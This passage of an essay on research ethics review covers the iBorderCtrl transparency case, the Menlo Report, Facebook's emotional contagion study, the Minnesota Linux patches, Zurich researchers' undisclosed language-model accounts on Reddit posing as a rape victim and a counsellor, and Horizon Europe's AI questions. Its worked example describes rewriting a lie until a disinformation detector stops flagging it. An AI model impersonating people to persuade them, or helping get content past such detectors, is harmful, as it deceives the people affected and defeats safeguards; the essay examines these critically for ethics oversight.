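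Statewatch's *EU research ethics in Horizon Europe* argues that iBorderCtrl's approval casts doubt on whether ethics screening can prevent "dehumanising technologies". Matthias Leese and colleagues raised a similar worry in a 2019 article, which the European Parliamentary Research Service summarises. Drawing partly on personal experience of EU security research, they warned that ethics work meant as criticism could end up only making projects look legitimate.

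The project's defenders could reply that people need research to find out whether a technology is unreliable or unacceptable. iBorderCtrl said on its website that such technologies might threaten human rights and that researchers should study and reduce these risks before anyone used them (quoted in Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). This is a reasonable defence of funding research into a doubtful technology, but it is weak in this case because the project did not evaluate its own error rate.

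The Commission still uses the same argument. In 2026 a member of the European Parliament asked about a newer EU-funded tool that looks for signs of lying in how people blink, laugh and move. Magnus Brunner, the migration commissioner, replied that funding research "does not imply" deployment, according to *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut* (Bonini, 2026). Brunner also said that the Commission had never funded projects "specifically developing" lie detectors for border checks. This is hard to reconcile with iBorderCtrl, which had a component called the Automatic Deception Detection System, unless "specifically" excludes projects that also developed other tools.

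### What the courts released

In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German civil-liberties campaigner who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked the agency for the project's ethics reports and other documents, including everything about its authorisation. The agency released very little, arguing that publication would help competitors and could damage the consortium's reputation. Similar arguments had been used to defend INDECT's secrecy. Breyer sued in March 2019.

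The General Court partly agreed with Breyer on 15 December 2021. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the agency had failed to decide on the request for the authorisation documents. The agency also had to examine each document, and could not keep one secret merely because the consortium had labelled it confidential. The judges ordered it to release passages about general questions that any such system would raise, but let it withhold assessments of the legal and ethical implications of iBorderCtrl itself. They found that Breyer had not shown an overriding public interest in seeing these assessments, and that the programme's rules on publishing results already served the public.

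Breyer had meanwhile recovered the blacked-out text of one document and put it online, and he had to pay the agency's resulting costs.

Breyer appealed, and on 7 September 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal. But it corrected the lower court on two points, according to the law firm DeBandt's *Breyer Case*. The lower court had relied partly on the right of EU institutions and member states to request information about results, but they must keep that information confidential, so this right does not inform the public. The lower court had also noted that the researchers were obliged to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice replied that this duty does not prove they complied, so it cannot justify refusing documents that would let people check. Neither mistake changed the outcome, because the lower court had added both arguments only for completeness.

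Patrick Breyer's *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* claims some lasting gains from the case: the EU can keep a project's tools and technologies secret but not everything about it, results are not automatically trade secrets, and the public can ask for documents while a project is still running. The agency released many more documents after the first judgment, although with large parts blacked out.

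The courts' distinction between general and specific questions gives the public the less useful part of the ethics work. Outsiders can find general discussions of lie detectors in a library, but they cannot get the reasoning about this particular system elsewhere, including its risk of false accusations and the safeguards against them. There is a case for some secrecy, since advisers may criticise a company more frankly if its competitors will not read the report. But the agency relied on commercial interests, and an assessment of whether a system discriminates is not usually a trade secret.

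The problem extends beyond iBorderCtrl. *Automation on the Move* (Chiusi, 2024) describes how researchers spent more than a year trying, and failing, to assess the methods and ethics of EU-funded border projects. However, a version of the maritime proposal's ethics report is public, with names and many quotations from the application blacked out. Readers can still follow the objections that led the panel to refuse clearance.

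## Computing research under rules written for medicine, 2012 to 2025

Buljan and colleagues suggested that many engineers who applied for EU grants did not notice that testing software on people raised an ethics issue. Similarly, *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), an attempt to adapt medical research ethics to computers and networks, found that American computer scientists often did not know they needed a review, or believed they were not studying human subjects.

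### Why computing fits badly

A doctor testing a drug knows who will take it and can ask for their consent first, but a computer scientist who records traffic on a main internet link may handle the messages of millions of people and have no practical way to ask them. Someone who studies a botnet, a network of home computers that criminals have taken over, cannot warn hundreds of thousands of owners.

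Computing researchers also often study machines. The US definition of a human subject covers only people "about whom" a researcher obtains data or private information. Someone who takes apart malicious software can reasonably argue that the data are about software, not people. But software also controls medical implants and power stations, so *The Menlo Report* proposes asking whether research could harm people, even if it has no human subjects.

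Computing research can affect bystanders. To learn how criminals control a piece of malicious software, a researcher may have to run it on a connected computer, from which it could infect other machines whose owners never joined the study.

American review boards can exempt research on existing public data from review, but *Social Data*, a survey of research using social media, argues that public access does not make such research ethical. For example, a woman may mention her insomnia in one public post and her divorce in another. A researcher who combines thousands of such posts to predict who is depressed produces information about her that she never published.

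### The Menlo Report

The Menlo Report came out of sixteen months of workshops and meetings funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It keeps the Belmont Report's three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. A year later, Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally (2013) published a companion to it, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*.

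Respect for persons also extends to people who are not the target of a study but are affected by it. Consent to one study does not cover another. Under the Common Rule, a review board can waive consent if asking everyone is impracticable, the risk is minimal, and the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare. The board can still require researchers to remove identifying details, or to tell people afterwards and let them have their data destroyed.

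The report also suggests that an internet provider could sometimes consent on its customers' behalf. This is a poor substitute for asking them, because a provider has a business to protect, whereas a parent who consents for a child usually wants what is best for the child.

The Menlo Report departs most from medical rules in its treatment of beneficence. Under this principle, researchers should list everyone the work might affect, including criminals, consider how "malicious actors" might use the published results, and then assess whether that harm could outweigh the benefits. The Common Rule bars review boards from making that assessment.

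Its treatment of security flaws shows why the job is hard. Publishing a flaw helps developers fix it but also helps criminals exploit it, and the criminals may act faster. The balance of benefit and harm therefore depends partly on when the researcher publishes.

The report's two obvious weaknesses are that it recommends no way of enforcing its principles and that it relies on help from boards that, by its own account, often lack computing expertise and may wrongly exempt a risky study. It also says boards should judge the risk of accidental infection in light of the crashes and infections that users already face. This comparison helps boards judge how serious a harm is, but it does not show that users have agreed to be infected by researchers.

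### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In January 2012, seven months before the Menlo Report appeared, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that collects friends' posts. For a week, it hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user loaded the page. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, wanted to know whether people pick up their friends' emotions.

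The effect was very small. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) points out that at Facebook's size, even a small effect could reach hundreds of thousands of users a day.

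The results appeared in June 2014 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics complained mainly that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study. Kramer and colleagues had written that accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy constituted informed consent. Accepting the policy did not meet the Nuremberg Code's standard for consent, because the policy did not tell users the purpose, length or methods of the experiment.

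Cornell's IRB decided that no review was necessary. In a statement reproduced by The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), the university explained that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results and no user data. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, had instead understood that the board had approved the study as work on a "pre-existing dataset".

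Neither account fits well with the paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research. If the Cornell researchers helped plan the experiment, it is a technicality that Facebook collected the data before they analysed the results.

Fiske also relayed the argument that Facebook filters feeds all the time, so the experiment resembled users' everyday experience. But the purpose was different, which matters when users have not been asked. Facebook normally chose posts it thought people would find relevant and engaging, while in the experiment it withheld posts to see whether that changed the emotions people expressed.

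The Common Rule did not bind Facebook because it does not cover research that private companies fund themselves. Cornell's board also found the rule inapplicable. The journal's own policy, however, required informed consent and compliance with the Declaration of Helsinki. The journal could have refused the paper, as the Declaration had urged journals to do with noncompliant research since 1975. Instead, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma defended the decision to publish but acknowledged that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

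Facebook then built its own review system, described in *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016). A senior researcher with ethics training considers every proposal and can quickly approve routine ones, such as a test of a button's colour. Studies of sensitive subjects or particular groups go to five experts in research, ethics, law and policy, and can start only if all five agree. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time. But Facebook appoints the reviewers, and they count benefits to the company among the reasons to proceed, so they are not the independent committee that the Declaration requires.

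### Minnesota's faulty Linux patches

Linux is an operating system that runs many of the world's servers and phones. Anyone can propose a change to its core, the kernel, by sending in a "patch". Experienced developers called maintainers check these patches. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could get a security flaw past the maintainers by hiding it in a patch that seemed helpful. They used false identities, in August 2020 according to a timeline that Machek (2021) quoted on the kernel's mailing list.

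The researchers sent Linux maintainers five patches from two anonymous e-mail addresses. Three contained planted bugs, and the maintainers rejected all three, though not necessarily because they had spotted the bugs. Of the other two patches, one was valid and the researchers had sent the other by accident. They later explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have looked out for the bad patches.

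The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted Wu and Lu's paper with scores in the top 5%. One reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody pursued it. When people objected on Twitter that November, the organisers told Wu and Lu to consult the university's IRB, although the experiment was already over. The board ruled that it was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

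IEEE S&P's later statement (2021) does not explain the board's ruling. The board may have read the federal definition as excluding the study because the data were "about" patches and a review process rather than the maintainers. That reading seems too narrow, since the researchers deceived particular people and studied how they responded.

 

The conference's committee could not agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but it found that the researchers had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment.

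In April 2021 another project by the same group drew wider attention to the affair. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the whole university from contributing. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) announced that the department had suspended the research and would investigate how it was approved.

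The conference committee concluded that the study broke the Menlo Report's guidelines. The researchers had deceived the maintainers, had not debriefed them and had risked putting bugs into critical software. The committee thought the researchers could have learned as much or more from a controlled experiment on a simulated project. Before the committee could vote on a retraction, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, partly so that nobody would copy their method. They now accepted that they should have approached the community's leaders first. This would have addressed their worry about forewarning reviewers, because a few leaders can approve a test without telling every reviewer, as happens when companies send staff fake phishing e-mails.

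Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on a Linux news site, argued over how serious this was. One called it a breach of the first principle of the Nuremberg Code. Another found the comparison absurd and said that, by this logic, anyone who posted a provocative comment to see the reaction would need an ethics committee. The second reader is right that wasting a maintainer's afternoon is nothing like infecting a prisoner, but the affair took more than an afternoon of work, because 85 developers helped to recheck the university's earlier contributions.

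The IRB treated the federal rule as inapplicable, and the researchers ignored the guidance that their own field had written for such studies.

### Zurich's AI accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some were written as if by people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. They checked the comments before posting them but did not tell members that they were arguing with AI, which broke the forum's rules.

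A faculty ethics committee had considered the plans in 2024. The university later said that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. Swiss law requires committee approval for research on diseases and the human body, and this study did not fall into that category. The forum's moderators also complained that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

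The moderators told their members about the experiment in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter review, including consultation with online communities before such experiments.

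In this case, a committee had identified the main problems in advance and the researchers ignored its advice. They argued that disclosure would have spoiled the experiment and that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. That method cannot measure whether the original posters would have changed their minds, but it shows that researchers could learn something about AI persuasion without deceiving anyone.

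Other researchers had used disguised accounts before the Zurich team did. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* describes a study in which they created automated Twitter accounts that simulated people and evaded the site's detection system. The paper also warns that good faith and a committee's approval do not guarantee that a study protects users' rights.

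### Ethics rules at conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so the organisers can enforce standards even when no law or university does. After the Minnesota affair, the IEEE symposium announced a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper whatever its technical merit, even if an IRB had approved the research.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) collects examples of such rules. USENIX Security, another leading security conference, required every submission for 2025 to discuss ethics. Authors had to consider harm during the research, just after publication and "in the future". The IEEE symposium generally expected authors who found security flaws to warn the makers of affected products 45 to 90 days before publication. This warning gives the makers time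 to act before publication reveals the flaws to criminals, and it is one of the few precautions against misuse that a reviewer can check.

Conference reviewers understand the technology better than most IRBs do, but they see a study only after it is over, so rejecting the Linux paper could not have given the maintainers their time back. Authors can also post a rejected paper on a preprint site, where Cranor and colleagues find less oversight.

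Reviewers may disagree about the ethics too. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe a 2015 study of internet censorship that used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge, to test which websites they could reach. This could have endangered people in countries that punish visits to banned sites. After long debate, the networking conference SIGCOMM published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy.

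### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked authors for a statement on the wider impact of their work, including "potential nefarious uses". The requirement covered papers with no human subjects, although authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but could flag ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

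Prunkl and colleagues compared this with other kinds of review as they stood at the time:

| Reviewer | Research covered | Effects considered | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRBs | Human subjects | Direct effects, good and bad | Before the research |
| Networking and similar conferences | Varies | Direct effects, good and bad | After the research |
| NeurIPS in 2020 | Nearly all | Wider effects, good and bad | After the research |
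| Funders' impact requirements | All | Wider effects, mainly good | Before the research |

None of these examined wider harms closely while researchers could still easily change their plans. This applies only to the impact section of Horizon 2020 applications, since the programme's separate ethics review included questions about misuse. Stanford University has since tried reviewing AI proposals for wider harms before releasing grants.

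Several NeurIPS referees complained on social media about the quality of the broader impact statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in detail and certainty.

An earlier British experiment suggests why. A research funder asked nanoscientists to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their proposals. Very few mentioned environmental effects and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and some later told interviewers that they felt "out of their depth". Applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields. This suggests that reviewers will learn little from adding another box to the form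 unless scientists also get help filling it in.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, on which authors state whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. A checklist is quicker to complete and easier to compare across papers, but authors can answer it with much less thought.

### Environmental harm and the burden of review

Some people want universities to review computing research for environmental harm, which it can cause without involving human subjects or being used by criminals. Gold and Purves (2026), in *Pushing the Limits*, looked for the ethics policies of 24 research-intensive British universities and found 22. Only 13 of these mentioned the environment, and the policies rarely made clear how much harm would trigger a review. A team that used no data about people could therefore use huge amounts of electricity to train a model without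 going through ethics review.

One proposal is to send a project to review if the answer to any of four questions is yes. Does it need specialist hardware, such as the graphics chips used to train AI? Does it use cloud computing for scale or convenience? Do its algorithms need more computing power or storage than ordinary desktop software? Does it rely on services that do any of these things, such as large language models?

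Reviewers would then apply seven criteria. Researchers would have to justify how much data they use, how long they store it and how much computation they need, and show that a simpler method would not work. They would also have to account for outside services, estimate carbon emissions and other environmental effects, and reuse equipment where possible. Much of this is easier to assess in advance than misuse, because a team can estimate its electricity consumption without predicting how other people will use its work.

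The problem with the fourth screening question is that it would require ethics review for a historian who uses a chatbot to translate a few letters, as well as for a laboratory training a large model. Gold and Purves warn against needless bureaucracy, but they reject a fixed numerical threshold because projects just above and below it would be almost identical. That objection applies to any threshold, including a speed limit, and a rough threshold would spare committees many trivial cases.

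Committees already have a reputation for burdening low-risk research. Critics cited by Prunkl and colleagues complain of excessive bureaucracy, inefficiency and widely varying decisions. A researcher may wait months for a decision that depends on which university employs them. Similar worries have helped keep most American companies outside the Common Rule. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) reports a prevailing view that extending the rule to all research on people would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially since most of the additional studies would carry little risk.

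Defenders of review can cite surveys in which people generally regard IRBs as useful and necessary for protecting subjects. They can also argue that a committee need not treat every study alike. A short screening form can release harmless studies, as Facebook's system does for tests of button colours, and leave more time for experiments that deceive people. But screening works only if the form collects the right facts and someone understands them; the Minnesota board had a form and still cleared the Linux study.

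## Horizon Europe's questions on AI and misuse, since 2021

When Horizon Europe began in 2021, the European Commission gave AI its own category in the ethics issues table. According to SHERPA's *Ethics by Design*, a recommendation from an EU-funded AI project, researchers building AI with EU money lacked ethical awareness and had little guidance, so the EU risked funding systems that damaged human rights. The new questions extend to people who take no part in the research. In the same reform, however, the Commission stopped asking its ethics experts about dual use and civil focus.

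### Where the old questions went

Most headings survived from Horizon 2020, including those on human participants, personal data and animals. The European Commission's *The Ethics Appraisal Scheme in Horizon Europe* (2021), a set of slides, explains what happened to the rest:

| Subject | Horizon 2020 | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | No heading of its own | Its own ethics category |
| Dual use | Ethics experts judged it | Applicants sign a declaration, which nobody checks |
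| Civil focus | Ethics experts judged it | Applicants sign a declaration, which scientific evaluators check |
| Misuse | Ethics experts judged it under its own heading | Security review for crime, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction; ethics experts for the rest, under whichever heading fits |

The treatment of dual use changed most drastically. Applicants now promise only to follow the relevant rules if their proposal involves dual-use items, in the export-control sense, or anything else that needs an authorisation. A team whose software would obviously interest an army has nothing to declare if the software is not a controlled item.

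Scientific evaluators now check whether a project is exclusively civil. Karatzas (2022), in *Horizon Europe Research Ethics*, explained that they say whether a proposal with a military component would score lower without that component, and that the decision to change or reject the proposal comes later, during grant preparation. If the maritime security consortium that an ethics panel turned down in 2020 applied today, it would have to satisfy these evaluators instead. They may know more about drones than an ethics panel does, but their standard briefing, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), tells them they need not comment on ethics.

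The maritime case shows that a panel could stop a project if it pursued concerns about dual use, so the loss may matter even though experts screening Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals had rarely raised them.

### The AI questions

The European Commission's self-assessment guide of July 2021 has a checklist for AI. Five of its questions apply to Horizon Europe:

| Question | What applicants must explain | Documents |
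|---|---|---|
| Does the project develop, deploy or use AI? | How people will know they are dealing with AI, what it can do and how it reaches decisions; how the team will avoid bias, protect fundamental rights and reduce other risks | Risk assessment with a plan to reduce the risks, and ethics approvals, if relevant |
| Could the AI stigmatise people or discriminate against them? | Measures to prevent this | None listed |
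| Does it interact with, replace or influence human decision-making? | How people will keep meaningful control of the most important decisions, and how those affected will learn of the AI's role | Information sheets and consent forms, if relevant |
| Could it harm society or the environment, through its intended applications or "plausible alternative uses"? | Why the project needs this technology; the risks and how the team will reduce them, including after release | In serious or complex cases, an algorithmic impact assessment or human-rights assessment |
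| Does it raise other issues, such as deceptive or addictive AI or lifelike robots? | How the team will deal with them | Risk assessment with a plan to reduce the risks |

The opening question is very broad, covering purchased tools as well as new systems, because the ethical issues an AI system raises can depend on how people use it. A chemist who sorts microscope images with commercial AI software must answer yes, as must a team building a system to select asylum seekers for interview. Reviewers therefore learn little from the answer until they read the explanation.

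The question about discrimination is easier to answer well than the one about human decisions, because a team can test for bias before it releases anything. On human decisions, an applicant can promise that an official will have to approve every recommendation, which sounds like meaningful control even if the official has ten seconds for each case and almost never disagrees with the computer.

The question about "plausible alternative uses" matters most for misuse. The Commission goes further than the American rules and the Declaration of Helsinki by explicitly asking applicants to consider what other people might do with their work. Its examples of social harm include mass surveillance and damage to democracy, the media, the labour market and personal freedoms. Applicants must also justify developing or using the technology at all.

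"Plausible" is a sensible limit, since any technology has some conceivable harmful use. But the guide does not define it, so one applicant may list only uses that somebody has already tried, while another may include anything a clever enemy could do. The Commission asks this question only in Horizon Europe. Applicants to the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, answer questions about autonomous weapons instead.

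Applicants who cannot yet identify the risks may describe how they will detect and deal with them later, or explain why they need no such procedure. This is realistic for AI, because a team may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. But it also allows a team to postpone the difficult thinking about risks until after it has received funding.

Reviewers may not see all the documents, because applicants can often keep them on file and send them only if the funder asks. Karatzas describes this approach as "risk-based & trust-based". Reviewers therefore rely mostly on the written explanation, which has two sections. The University of Ljubljana notes that each is limited to 5,000 characters, although applicants can add an annex.

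Scientific evaluators used to assess the technical robustness of any AI in a proposal, meaning its accuracy, reliability, safety and resistance to attack, and the ethics experts took this assessment into account. Since the 2025 work programme, applicants have had to demonstrate robustness only if the call topic requires it, according to the European Commission's briefing. The change spares some applicants pointless paperwork, but ethics experts may now have to judge the harm a system could do when no one has assessed how often it is wrong.

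### Is ethics by design compulsory?

Ethics by design means building ethical requirements into an AI system from the start of its development. At the Commission's request, Dainow and Brey (2021) wrote guidance on this approach in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*. They derive requirements for the finished system and tasks for its developers from six principles: respect for human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability with human oversight.

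The Commission's slides suggest "counterfactual evaluation" as a check for bias. To test recruitment software, a team could change a candidate's sex, leave the rest of the application alone and see whether the score changes.

Some requirements deal with later misuse. Developers must reduce the harm that particular groups could suffer if someone diverts a system from its original purpose. If a system could be used in politics, the media or online communities, developers must assess whether it might amplify fake news and deepfakes or help someone manipulate voters.

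Applicants get conflicting answers about whether they have to follow this approach. Dainow and Brey call it "not mandatory", and a disclaimer adds that their document is not official EU guidance. But two months earlier, in its misuse note of September 2021, the European Commission had told all projects developing or using AI that they "must" adopt ethics by design, and referred them to these guidelines. The self-assessment guide is narrower and tells applicants to use the method for highly innovative work.

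Perhaps the Commission means that every AI project must consider ethics from the start but can choose its own method. That would be a reasonable rule, but applicants have to infer it. Dainow and Brey make this harder by writing "MUST" in capitals throughout a document that they say is optional. The published text also contains what look like leftover editing comments, including one that begins, "Can we think of adding requirements on data trusts".

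### Two reviews for misuse

Under the Commission's misuse note, applicants report security risks in the security issues table and other misuse in the ethics issues table. The Commission's examples for the ethics table are surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties, and profiling tools that someone could use to harass or stigmatise a minority.

To find possible misuse, applicants should ask what would happen if their results "ended up in the wrong hands", whether the results could serve other purposes, and whether those would be unethical. The self-assessment guide repeats much of this advice but has no checklist for misuse, though it has one for each of the nine ethics categories. For an AI project, the question about other purposes is the closest fit.

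A separate security review makes sense because a laboratory working on a dangerous virus may need security clearances and classified reports, which few ethicists know much about. But the division depends on who misuses the results and why, which applicants usually cannot know. Software that finds one face in a crowd could help a terrorist locate a politician or a government identify demonstrators. The Commission's note allows applicants to fill in both tables, but each review is then responsible for only part of the danger.

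Disinformation fits the division particularly badly. Using software to spread false stories that help sell worthless shares is fraud and belongs in the security table, but using the same software to spread lies about a minority without breaking any law belongs in the ethics table.

The Commission suggests precautions such as staff training, dummy data, export restrictions, independent advisers and publishing only part of the results. Where human rights are at risk, it also suggests a human-rights impact assessment. Either review can turn such measures into contractual obligations. Most of these precautions work best while the team still controls the results, because it can do very little once a model is on thousands of other people's computers.

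### Guidance from 2021 and the AI Act

The self-assessment guide predates ChatGPT by more than a year. It describes the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as a proposal, although the EU adopted it in 2024. Applicants were still using this version of the guide in 2026. Fernandez-Ranada's slides from March and the University of Ljubljana's guide from April both refer to it. Fernandez-Ranada also wrote "Coming up" under the heading of artificial intelligence, so new guidance may be on its way.

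The guide's age matters because every ethics report states that funded researchers must follow the guide. Eureka has a newer one, *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), but it is for applicants to a different scheme, Eurostars, which supports research by smaller companies. In July 2023 Eureka added information about the AI Act, and in June 2025 it added information about the Act's implementation, so keeping such a guide up to date is evidently not very hard.

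The AI Act does not apply to most research. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes two exemptions, according to the AI Act Explorer. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Using an ordinary AI product for scientific work does not make it exempt, and tests in real-world conditions have their own rules.

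Researchers covered by the exemptions should still follow recognised ethical standards, so ethics review may be the main outside check on an EU-funded AI project until the system is released.

It can be hard to tell where research ends. For medical AI, *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* suggests that purely technical checks, unrelated to a system's clinical purpose, may still count as development, while other trials could count as real-world testing and come under the Act. It also lists ways a company might try to avoid the rules, such as deploying a system abroad or adding live data to a supposed simulation. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, people affected by the Act have asked for clearer advice on both exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development.

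The Commission also publishes guidelines on generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. It released the third version on 8 May 2026, and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) describes the changes as limited and technical. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are not binding. They recommend that researchers take responsibility for anything they produce with AI, disclose substantial use of it, check the citations it produces and avoid giving it confidential material.

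These guidelines mention large-scale misinformation as a danger of generative AI, but their advice is mainly for researchers who use such tools, not those who build and release them. They are also meant to prevent "misuse", but mostly in the sense of poor or dishonest research practice, which the EU's misuse note explicitly excludes. A team could use a chatbot responsibly in its research and still publish a model that helps propagandists.

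### A disinformation detector goes through the forms

Suppose two universities, a fact-checking charity and a small company want to build an open language model that detects disinformation in twelve languages. They will collect 20 million public social-media posts and pay people to label some as true or misleading. Real examples are scarce in the smaller languages, so another model will write thousands of false stories for training. Forty journalists from outside the consortium will test the detector. The team will then publish the model, its code and all the training data.

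The applicants answer no to the questions about embryos, human tissue and animals. They can also answer no to the questions about non-EU countries if all the partners, data and servers stay inside the EU.

The applicants answer yes to the question about human participants because of the journalists, who must be given information sheets and consent forms. The people labelling posts may not count as participants, because the category excludes the staff of partners and subcontractors. But they may spend weeks reading hateful or violent messages, which a careful applicant would raise under health and safety.

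The answer to the question on personal data is also yes, since posts can reveal people's politics, religion or health. Fernandez-Ranada tells applicants to check a platform's terms and make sure the data are really public.

The AI questions take more thought:

- **Use of AI:** yes. The team must explain to the journalists how the detector works and how often it makes mistakes.
- **Discrimination:** yes. The detector may wrongly flag posts in a minority dialect because it saw few examples in training. The team can compare its error rates across languages and dialects.
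- **Human decisions:** yes. Journalists and, later, website moderators may rely on its scores. The team promises that a person will always decide whether to remove a post.
- **Alternative uses:** yes. A government could use the detector to find its critics. A propagandist could run a false story through it, rewrite the parts it objects to and repeat this until the story passes.
- **Other issues:** the team will probably say no, because the detector does not deceive anyone. But by publishing all its training data, it would put thousands of ready-made false stories online.

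In the security table, the team should say that fraudsters could use the same trick to get their messages past a filter. It might easily leave this out, because it thinks of the project as a defence against deception. The team also declares that the project is exclusively civil and that it will follow the rules on any dual-use items.

The risks then go to different people:

| Risk | Who examines it | How they could miss it |
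|---|---|---|
| Journalists do not understand the trial | Ethics experts | Unlikely, since consent is a routine check |
| The data expose people's political views | Ethics experts | The team assumes that public posts need no protection |
| The detector discriminates against a minority | Ethics experts | Nobody has assessed its error rates |
| A government uses it to find critics | Ethics experts | The team considers only well-meaning users |
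| Fraudsters use it to get past filters | Security reviewers | The team leaves the security table blank |
| Propagandists use it to improve lawful lies | Ethics experts | The experts assume that security reviewers will handle it |
| An army uses it to improve its own propaganda | Nobody has to examine it as a military use | The project's own aim is civil |

Two ethics experts would screen the proposal. The European Commission's *The Ethics Screening* (2022), a set of slides for these experts, gives examples of serious or complex cases, such as AI that could significantly harm democracy or the media, including through plausible alternative uses. Another example is intrusive data collection such as web-crawling. The detector should therefore go to a full ethics assessment.

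But the experts could also decide that the likely harm was not significant, or that the team had dealt with it well. They would then clear the project, perhaps on condition that it appoint an ethics adviser. The Commission does not let experts add comments or recommendations to the report on a cleared proposal, except on a few matters such as the adviser's duties. Under Horizon 2020, experts who noticed the plan to publish the false stories could have written a requirement at this stage. Now they would usually have to send the whole project to assessment or say nothing about it. The new system saves time on trivial conditions, which were common, but makes small, useful corrections harder.

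A full assessment panel could go much further by requiring the team to withhold the false stories and to measure how easily someone could rewrite a lie until the detector failed to flag it. It could also ask for an ethics review just before release, when the team would know far more about the model than it did when it applied. The timing matters because the team could not retrieve copies of the model after an open release and would have little hope of finding out who was using them. This would limit what the team could do under a risk plan for the period after deployment, which the Commission wants such plans to cover.

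The AI Act would do little to help before then, because development would normally be exempt, though the journalists' trial might count as real-world testing. Once newsrooms started using the detector, the team could no longer say it was solely for research.

### Who can judge the answers?

If the team writes that it will "monitor potential misuse and take appropriate action", a reviewer has to decide whether this is good enough. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2025) criticises the AI chapter of the Commission's guide for listing ethical concerns without explaining how to evaluate applicants' answers. It also describes the wider EU guidelines on trustworthy AI as too broad and complex to apply directly to a particular project.

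The criticism is largely right, although the European Commission gives its experts more than the screening slides. Its *HE MSCA PF Manual for Ethics Experts* (2024) includes examples of serious and less sensitive cases, which help experts decide which proposals need a closer look. Judging whether a plan to prevent misuse would work is a different skill, and it requires some knowledge of the technology and of the people who might abuse it.

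The Commission tells experts that they need not send standard medical research to a full assessment, because local and national bodies can apply established rules. AI has fewer settled rules, so its review depends more on the judgement of individual reviewers. In 2022, Karatzas asked of AI, "Who is ready?", and listed training and the workload of ethics committees among the challenges.

The Commission has offered an online course on ethics by design, and in July 2022 it used invented proposals to train experts. The experts worked in groups, and each had up to 30 minutes to read a case and write a report before the group discussed it. The discussion was probably the most useful part, since it showed them where other experts disagreed.

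Aucouturier and Grinbaum developed a three-hour course for members of research ethics committees as part of iRECS, an EU-funded project. It starts with an hour's introduction to AI. The trainees then review invented medical projects in groups and compare their findings. They have a two-page checklist and a glossary of twelve terms, such as "hallucination" and "adversarial attack".

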